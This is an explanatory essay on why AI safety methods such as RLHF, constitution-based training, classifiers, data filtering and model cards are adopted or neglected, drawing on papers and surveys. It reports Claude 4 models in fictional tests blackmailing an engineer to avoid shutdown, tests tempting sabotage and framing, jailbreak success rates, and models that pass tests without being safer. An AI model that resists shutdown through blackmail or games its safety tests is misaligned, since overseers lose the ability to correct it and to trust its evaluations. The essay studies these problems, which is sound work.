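Nobody knows how to write a formula that tells a robot exactly what counts as a well-scrambled egg. A rough formula is risky, because the robot may satisfy it without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to wider concerns about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, had people judge behaviour instead of describing it:

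1. A simulated robot moves around, and the software picks pairs of video clips one to two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip in each pair is better.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The robot practises to earn higher scores, and the software sends new clips to the person.

The reward model turns scores into a prediction with this formula:

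chance that the person prefers A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score relative to B's.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" set out to reduce the human time needed to train reinforcement learning systems. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than people could practically watch. The paper used a reward model trained on people's comparisons of short video clips, so people had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so 700 of them took less than an hour, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Contractors could do the work after reading one or two sentences of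 instructions, whereas the seL4 proof needed people with PhD-level training.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. A likely continuation of a request is not always a helpful answer to it. When someone asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories.

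*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Next, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 more requests, and training made answers more likely if the reward model gave them high scores.

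Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The raters were mostly the contractors who had supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate. A bigger limitation is that people can prefer an answer that isn't safe. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and its output was more toxic than GPT-3's when both were asked for toxic text.

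### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by making a system safer. Ouyang and colleagues warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", and measured the tax on their own. They give computing costs in petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day. The last stage of training InstructGPT took 60 of these, and training GPT-3 had taken 3,640:

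60 ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.6%

This leaves out the contractors' pay and the experiments along the way. RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the final stage of training.

RLHF gave OpenAI a much better product. Making models larger was the usual way to improve them, but RLHF did more for customers than a hundredfold increase in size. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, also conclude that the largest benefit of techniques such as RLHF is that they make models more helpful. OpenAI therefore had a reason to use RLHF even if nobody there cared about safety. But better products also bring in money that companies can spend on more powerful models, so RLHF may have sped up the arrival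 of the systems that worried some safety researchers.

None of the five explanations for disuse applies to RLHF. It worked, was cheap, suited the networks companies already had, benefited the company that paid for it, and spread without a law requiring it. Its success is therefore easy to understand, but RLHF alone can't show which of these conditions mattered most. Conditions were less favourable for later techniques.

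| Technique | What it costs the company | What it protects against | Known users in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on written principles | Writing the principles and producing training examples | Bad behaviour in situations the trainers did not foresee | Anthropic |
| Input and output classifiers | Extra computing on each request; refusals of harmless requests | Misuse, such as help with weapons | Several large developers, including Meta |
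| Filtering training data | Skills that honest customers may also want | Misuse that needs specialised knowledge | Moonshot |

### Training on written principles

Human raters are expensive, and they may not understand what an advanced model is doing. Anthropic therefore wrote down principles and had AI models judge answers against them. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is public and sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models. Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, is one of its authors. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, the constitution runs to 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it to train its models both from examples and by reinforcement.

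Anthropic found that, in fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. This training had worked for chatbots, but it did not prepare the models to act on their own.

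Kutasov and colleagues then compared several kinds of extra training for one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
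| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence that reasons help, because the AI behaved well in both sets of examples. The advice data never showed an AI in a dilemma, yet it worked about as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit the constitution, and misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped that step.

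The model trained on the advice data also carried its good behaviour over to other situations better, doing best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it behaved badly far more often than the later Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in other ways. Training on test-like cases can also make the test unreliable, because a model may then pass without being any safer elsewhere.

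Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. They were easy to adopt because they only add data to a training process the company already runs. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to use them, since it sells agents and few customers would want one that might blackmail them.

Regular use doesn't show that the methods are sufficient. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out that it would choose a catastrophic action in some other situation. They don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they say the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable. The experiments showed only that some training carries over to new situations better than other training.

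### Classifiers on what goes in and out

In this setting, a classifier is a program that reads a user's request or the model's reply and blocks anything that looks dangerous. A company can add one to a finished model and update it without retraining the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their controls and monitoring in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that new models might help somebody make a biological weapon. Meta's LlamaFirewall protects the company's agents in a similar way.

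Part of the tax falls on innocent users. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company handles 10 million conversations a day, and in 1,000 of them the user wants help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others would stop 950 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, more than ten for each dangerous one. The company could make the classifier less strict to block fewer harmless conversations, but it would then miss more of the dangerous ones.

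Determined attackers still get past companies' safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that when attackers try to trick a leading model with specially written inputs, they succeed about half the time if they have ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067

A defence that stops 93% of single attempts can fail about half the time against an attacker who tries ten times. This is a reason to use several safeguards at once. If the attacker had to beat two independent layers of this strength on the same attempt, the chance of success within ten tries would fall to about 4%. Real layers are probably not independent, since a trick that gets past the model may also get past a classifier built from a similar model.

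### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Classifiers offer little protection for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can run the models without the classifiers. Developers have tried to make such models unlearn dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people reversed the unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. The other option is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. Delaney and colleagues thought in 2024 that filtering would probably work less well than unlearning, because a model could infer the missing facts from the rest of its data. Bengio and colleagues cite newer evidence suggesting that filtering may prevent misuse of open-weight models more reliably.

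Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how several models did on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
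| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain from the new training, so the released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

One likely reason is that Moonshot filtered the training data late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the filtering probably didn't remove what K3 had already learned. Another likely reason is that hacking depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot evidently kept a strong coding product, but measuring how much filtering hurt its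 coding performance, if at all, would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test.

Moonshot said it made the cuts because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It was also under political pressure. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers had found that K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection, and Constantin notes that the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. The cuts may have been partly an attempt to avoid a penalty. They give the public limited protection, because a would-be hacker can download DeepSeek's model instead.

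### Debate and certified robustness

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the 2017 paper, also helped to propose AI debate in 2018. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The judge could not check every line of a 10,000-line program for a security hole, but if one side says the hole is in line 4,312, the judge only has to follow an argument about that line. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, which may not hold if one side is very persuasive.

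In 2024, Delaney and colleagues described debate as mostly not yet ready for use, and expected companies to prefer techniques that became useful sooner. RLHF and debate shared some inventors, who worked at a leading company, so a lack of status or access is a poor explanation for the difference in adoption. Companies also had less need for debate while contractors could judge a chatbot's answers themselves. That is changing as agents take on longer and more specialised work, so companies have more reason to want debate now than when OpenAI built InstructGPT.

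Certified robustness is a proof that no small change to an input can change a network's decision. In a very simple image classifier, for example, the score for "stop sign" might exceed the score for "speed limit" by:

2 × (brightness of first pixel) − (brightness of second pixel)

If both pixels have brightness 1, the lead is 1. If an attacker can change each by up to 0.1, the worst case is 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7. The lead is still positive, so the attacker can't change the answer. If the attacker can change each by 0.4, the worst case is −0.2 and the proof fails.

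A large network repeats calculations like this through many layers, and the worst-case estimates usually become too loose to prove anything useful. More exact methods take too much computing. The guarantee also suits chatbots poorly because it covers only slight changes to a message, and an attacker can rewrite the whole message. Companies more often use adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to resist. This provides no certificate, and new attacks keep succeeding, but it works on models of any size. Certified robustness could still suit a small network with a narrow job.

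### What companies publish and what they use

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Research area | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 24% |
| Robustness | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Safety by design | 3% |
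| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% |

They expected little change in the last three areas, for reasons that match several of the explanations for disuse. Safety by design, which includes guaranteed safe AI, would require companies to move away from deep learning, which has no well-researched alternative. Multi-agent safety deals with harm that arises when several AI systems interact, and it may be hard to tell which company is to blame. Model organisms are AIs that researchers deliberately train to behave badly in order to study them, much as biologists study mice. A company that does this may attract bad publicity, encourage regulation, or create evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit.

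Commercial benefit doesn't explain everything in the table. Interpretability accounted for almost a quarter of the papers, even though it had little immediate value to customers. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may be the reason.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger analysis, found a similar pattern. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk topics such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities'.

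But counts of papers are a poor measure of what companies use. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, though they describe these techniques as widely deployed. The InstructGPT paper, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from their data, which contain only an earlier version with no citation count. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, partly because their search rules excluded relevant work by DeepMind.

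Companies also have reasons to keep safety research private. A paper on how to resist attacks may help attackers, and a technique that makes models both safer and more useful may help competitors. Sometimes research goes unpublished because nobody wants to spend time writing the paper. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished. Strauss and colleagues found some signs that companies and universities published less generative-AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

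This limits what outsiders can say about unused techniques. A company with no papers on debate might be using it every day, might have tried it and found it didn't work, or might never have looked at it. The public record would look the same in all three cases unless the company explained what it had done or let outside assessors in.

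## Why are responsible-AI toolkits and checklists often left unused?

Leading AI companies reveal little about which safety techniques they use internally. Researchers know more about the wider technology industry, because they have interviewed and surveyed its staff for years. Most of this research concerns responsible AI, a name for work on making AI systems fair, transparent, private and safe. Many of its tools cost nothing to download and are far simpler than a formal proof, so the price of the tools can't explain why practitioners have often ignored them. (Staff time is another matter.)

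A fairness toolkit, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, is software that measures whether an AI system treats groups of people differently and may help reduce the difference. A model card is a short document that comes with a model and describes its training, test results, intended uses and limitations. An ethics checklist gives a team questions to answer as it builds a product. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method, which developers can use to compare, for example, how often different models produce hate speech.

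### What a fairness toolkit needs from the developer

Suppose a company uses AI to shortlist job applicants and wants to know whether the system is unfair to women. A toolkit can't produce an answer until the developer supplies several things.

| What the developer supplies | In this example | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A protected attribute, such as race or sex | Sex | The company never recorded it, or the law restricts its use |
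| The groups to compare | Men and women | Some groups are too small to measure reliably |
| The right answers | Which applicants were really qualified | The records reflect past managers' prejudices |
| A definition of fairness | Qualified men and women have equal chances | Other definitions give other results |
| A threshold | The women's rate must be at least 80% of the men's | Nobody has decided how large a gap is acceptable |

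AI Fairness 360 alone offers more than 70 measures of fairness, according to Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*. Two of the common definitions are enough to show the difficulty. Say that 100 men and 100 women apply, of whom 50 men and 30 women are qualified (all these figures are invented). The AI shortlists 50 men, 40 of them qualified, and 30 women, 24 of them qualified. The definition in the table, called equal opportunity, looks only at qualified applicants:

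qualified men shortlisted = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%

qualified women shortlisted = 24 ÷ 30 = 80%

By this definition the system is perfectly fair. Demographic parity compares all applicants, qualified or not:

all men shortlisted = 50 ÷ 100 = 50%

all women shortlisted = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

Now the women's rate is only 60% of the men's, so the system fails. The toolkit can calculate both results, but a person has to choose between them. The choice depends partly on why the records show fewer qualified women. If past managers underrated women, the problem won't show up in the equal-opportunity result. A data scientist may have neither the knowledge nor the authority to settle that.

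### What practitioners told researchers

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which people in industry took part. The reviewers found the studies by searching databases in computer science and other fields and by following citations. Interviews featured in 106 of the studies and surveys in 28, and only two included a controlled experiment, so the evidence is mostly what people say about their own work. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which created the fairness toolkit Fairlearn, and all nine had published research of the kind they were reviewing.

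Interview studies have found that use of the tools has grown. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of fairness toolkits until a researcher showed them one. Since 2023, many have reported using toolkits to check products, often after adapting them. Checklists rarely featured in daily work in the early studies, but by 2024 some data scientists and product managers were rewriting the items to fit their own procedures. Model cards have also spread. "Left unused" is therefore partly out of date, though interviews can't show what share of companies use any of these tools. Researchers have also mostly interviewed people in a few kinds of job, including responsible-AI specialists, who are probably the most likely to use the tools.

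Of the 161 studies, more than 120 mention that practitioners lack knowledge or training, more than 120 that companies give the work low priority, and more than 100 that the tools are too general for the product or the stage of work. These counts overlap heavily. They show that the complaints are common, but not which obstacle does the most to prevent use.

Some people who want to use the tools lack the knowledge to use them well. In interviews from 2021 to 2025, practitioners described a steep learning curve and often did not understand how fairness measures differ. Some ran every measure in a toolkit, then picked which results to use to argue that their model was fair. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded sex. This often fails because other information, such as a career break, can reveal a person's sex. Deleting the column also leaves the company unable to measure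 the gap between men and women. All these people would count as users in an adoption survey.

Whether a toolkit gets used also depends on how easily it fits into existing work. In the interviews for *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), ten of eleven participants said their workplaces would adopt a toolkit only if it fitted in easily. Eight remarked that Fairlearn's commands resemble those of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Both comments concern perceived ease of use, which predicts whether people use office software.

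But a familiar set of commands doesn't help if the toolkit checks the wrong thing. Most fairness toolkits examine a model's predictions, but bias can enter much earlier, when a team decides what to predict or hires people to label the data. The toolkits also suit systems that sort people or things into categories, but a chatbot's developer needs to know whether it invents facts or manipulates lonely users, which comparing two percentages can't show. Requirements also vary by industry, since a bank has to follow lending law and a hospital has clinical guidelines. Yet Deng and colleagues found that only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a new tool for a particular product, industry or stage of work. One of these was Farsight, which researchers designed with ten practitioners. It points out possible harms while a developer is still working on a prototype, much as Facebook's Infer reported bugs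 while programmers still had the code in mind.

Practitioners also said they lacked time and staff. The product team usually sets the schedule, so the people checking for bias may have time only for a superficial test. Managers often resist if the work would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups have even fewer resources. Some practitioners feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise, which would count as symbolic adoption.

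Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may differ.

### What developers mean by "AI safety"

Many developers build products on models that somebody else trained. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 16 of these developers, surveyed another 86, and compared their concerns with 874 reported AI incidents.

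When asked about AI safety, the interviewees talked about concrete failures: false statements (hallucinations), leaks of private data, bias and unreliable results. One described a project to check that a model's answers were not offensive or against local law. The interviewers steered people back to such failures if they strayed into subjects like superintelligence, so the study can't show how many also worried about losing control of AI. But it does suggest that when a researcher offers these developers "a safety method", they may expect something quite different.

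The incidents also differed from the developers' priorities. Irresponsible or unintended use of a product featured in 31% of them, yet survey respondents rated it the least important of eight concerns. (They still gave it 4.2 out of 5.)

Respondents rated poor documentation of the models and datasets they relied on as their greatest difficulty, tied with a shortage of staff. But documenting their own work was among the things they did least often, and 24% to 34% gave it low priority, depending on the type of failure. Developers spend time writing the documentation, while most of the benefit seems to go to strangers who build on the model later.

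### Model cards with the safety section missing

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, gives developers a template for model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. More than half of the models had no card, though those with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads.

| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
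|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model and left out its flaws. Even the 2% for environmental impact overstates their effort, because model-building software wrote about 85% of those sections automatically.

By July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* that 14% had a section related to risk, but most of these sections were still the blank template. Only 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, had any substantial information about risk.

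Many of these models are probably experiments that hardly anyone uses, so popular models are a fairer test. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the 500 most downloaded in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% of the 500 included safety-specific information. Often this was a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. Within this group, more popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation. The amount depended mainly on which company made the model, and Google and Meta wrote more than most. Company habits therefore seem to matter more than user demand.

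Results were less encouraging in a larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which used software to extract documentation from 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Information about limitations and responsible use was usually thin or missing, although the software may have overlooked details that a human reader would find. The four studies used different methods, so their figures don't form a trend.

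Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Over the next three weeks, downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. Most developers had not written a good card, even though writing one takes little time and may attract users. Perhaps they didn't know about the benefit, or didn't care how often people downloaded a free model. The 40 minutes also covers only the writing, and a developer who has never tested a model for safety would have to do that before having any results to report.

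### Benchmarks that companies don't use

Researchers who build safety tools may not find out whether anyone uses them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks at universities or companies. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference. "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used," he said. He had planned to keep improving it, but without feedback he saw little reason to. Four of the five had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to.

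The participants working in industry checked their companies' products with internal tests instead of published benchmarks. The tests drew on user feedback, logs of real conversations, and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

Companies had good reasons to prefer their own safety tests to public benchmarks. Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in the training data of new models, which then do well on those prompts without being any safer. One benchmark builder therefore estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. A benchmark also stops being informative when every model scores close to 100%, and some may mostly track how capable a model is. Benchmarks can also miss new harms, such as the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs. A company can keep its own tests secret and revise them whenever its users start doing something new.

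Experts may not agree on the right answers. A participant who worked on mental health said clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He held repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring their judgements closer. Another participant thought a benchmark should record such disagreement, because people in different places have different ideas of what is harmful.

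A benchmark can become steadily less useful because its builders don't hear from users and so don't update it, which gives companies even less reason to use it. Private tests avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check how good they are. The study had only five participants, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, so we can't tell from it how common any of this is.

### Bad tools, or no power to act on the results?

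Much of this evidence supports the view that the tools are badly designed. People misunderstand the measures, and the toolkits often don't fit their products. Some tools are also out of date. Mim looked at 62 fairness projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that developers were actively maintaining only 20. If design is the main problem, staff should use a better tool more, even without extra time or authority.

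A better tool would not help much, however, if nobody acts on its results. In the hiring example, a data scientist might calculate every figure correctly and then learn that the launch will go ahead anyway. After that happens a few times, there is little point in running the toolkit. In some companies, managers now consider good documentation when they judge an employee's performance. Deng and colleagues report that this kept people documenting even though it took a lot of work. The incentive had changed, apparently without much improvement in the documents or templates.

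These explanations are hard to separate because companies created responsible-AI jobs and policies in the same years that the toolkits spread. They also overlap, since a confusing tool takes more time to learn. In general, design probably has more influence on which tool people choose, and authority probably has more influence on whether the results change the product.

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) dispute the assumption behind much of this debate that a company starts with clear principles and then fails to put them into practice. They interviewed 14 people who develop or oversee AI for fighting human trafficking. Nearly everyone in this field wants to help victims, so indifference is less likely to explain disagreements there than in an ordinary company.

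The interviewees still had very different ideas about privacy. One worked on a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't record IP addresses, and includes a quick-exit button. An investigator wanted to link as much data as possible to find victims, and called protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause". The investigator did secure the data already collected, as the law requires. Both could truthfully tick a checklist box that said "We protect personal data".

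Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that a concern can go unaddressed at several stages. People may not notice it, or may decide something else matters more. They may lack the money or authority to act, or they may build a safeguard that nobody deploys or maintains. A checklist can also leave out the most important decisions, such as one team's choice not to collect photographs of workers because of the risk of harm. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that teams record their reasons and rejected options as they work.

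This correction is useful because neither a better toolkit nor more staff would settle what privacy should mean. But it doesn't solve the problem of authority. One interviewee wanted to work closely with the future users of a tool for detecting forced labour but lacked the resources, and never finished the prototype. Another, who sold software for monitoring supply chains, said that most companies don't care about harm to workers and act only under pressure from investors. "A gap between principle and practice" still seems a fair description of those companies.

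## Do voluntary commitments, laws and audits turn safety proposals into practice?

A company that responds to harm only when investors press it will probably ignore a better checklist too. Whether such a company does the work may depend on whether anybody requires it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay from the effective altruism community, argues that better safety research could even make a catastrophe more likely as long as companies are free to ignore the research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.)

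### Is safety research optional without regulation?

The essay rests on four premises:

- Companies with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and their AI helps with the research.
- Cautious companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones, because safety tests take time and computing power.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong policy work, cautious companies adopt more of the new safety methods than reckless ones do.

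If researchers show that models need another safeguard, cautious companies slow down to add it, while reckless ones skip it and pull ahead. Their lead brings in more money and better AI, so it keeps growing. The essay concludes that the leading company would be more reckless if safety research were strong and policy weak than if both were weak. It recommends spending more on policy, if possible without cutting research.

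The essay calls the second premise perhaps its weakest. In an invented example, a reckless company releases a new model every 10 weeks, and a cautious one adds two weeks of safety tests. Over 120 weeks, the reckless company releases 12 models and the cautious one 10. If researchers persuade the cautious company to add another two-week test, it releases only eight or nine. If they instead find a way to run the existing tests in one week, it releases almost 11, so research can also narrow the gap. Training on human feedback improved the product, which gave reckless and cautious companies the same reason to use it.

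The essay also considers the objection that investors and business customers might prefer safer companies. It replies that investors who wanted safety would be paying for more safety research. Another objection is that a reckless company might lose more time to an accident than it saved on tests. The essay replies that a misaligned AI might hide its faults until it was too late to fix them.

So far, the most cautious company has not fallen behind. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade among nine companies. The same report calls the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and exploit software flaws unprecedented. This is only one company, and a C+ suggests that its caution has limits.

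Cautious companies may also weaken their commitments to keep up with competitors. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their AI came close to a danger limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. These changes are good evidence for the requirement explanation, at least for the most expensive safety measures.

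### What companies did about their White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments had no penalties and no monitoring system. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

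The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%.

Companies scored highest, at 92%, on content provenance, which means marking AI-generated sound and images to show where they came from. Many companies got these points automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images. The eight that did still averaged 84%, more than the average for any other commitment. One likely reason is that they had a shared technical standard to follow, Content Credentials, and six of the eight helped run the group behind it. This fits the view that packaging matters, although companies that help run a standard are also more likely to use it.

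They scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds, so the average can't exceed 21%.) These scores don't show that security was poor, because the companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and describing them in detail could help a thief. Some signatories mostly don't develop models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to score 67%, so the others could probably have said more.

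We can't tell from the study whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better.

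### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models and deciding what protections they need. It consists mostly of if-then promises. For example, if tests show that a model could give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon, the company must add stronger safeguards before releasing the model.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that assesses AI companies and their models. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The latest count, from September 2026, is still 12. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed in Seoul but have not published a framework, while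 DeepSeek and Alibaba have done neither.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework received 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% on one it handled in an exemplary way. A phrase like "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

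| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for a company that copied the best practice of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Some of the low scores reflect unfinished science. Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a new model will cause a disaster, so it is hard to set a numerical limit. Unfinished science doesn't explain the low governance scores, because companies can copy decades of practice from other industries. A company can appoint a senior risk officer without a research breakthrough, yet the median score for having one was 0%. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audits.

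The criteria are deliberately demanding, and they measure documents rather than behaviour, so a company with good private practices and a thin framework would score badly. A company can also fail to do what its framework promises. Elon Musk's company xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released its model Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific danger limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final version, published a month after the model came out, omitted them.

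There is some evidence that frameworks are more than symbolic. In 2025, three leading companies added extra safeguards against biological weapons after inconclusive tests, which is what an if-then promise should produce. But they may have done so partly for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits.

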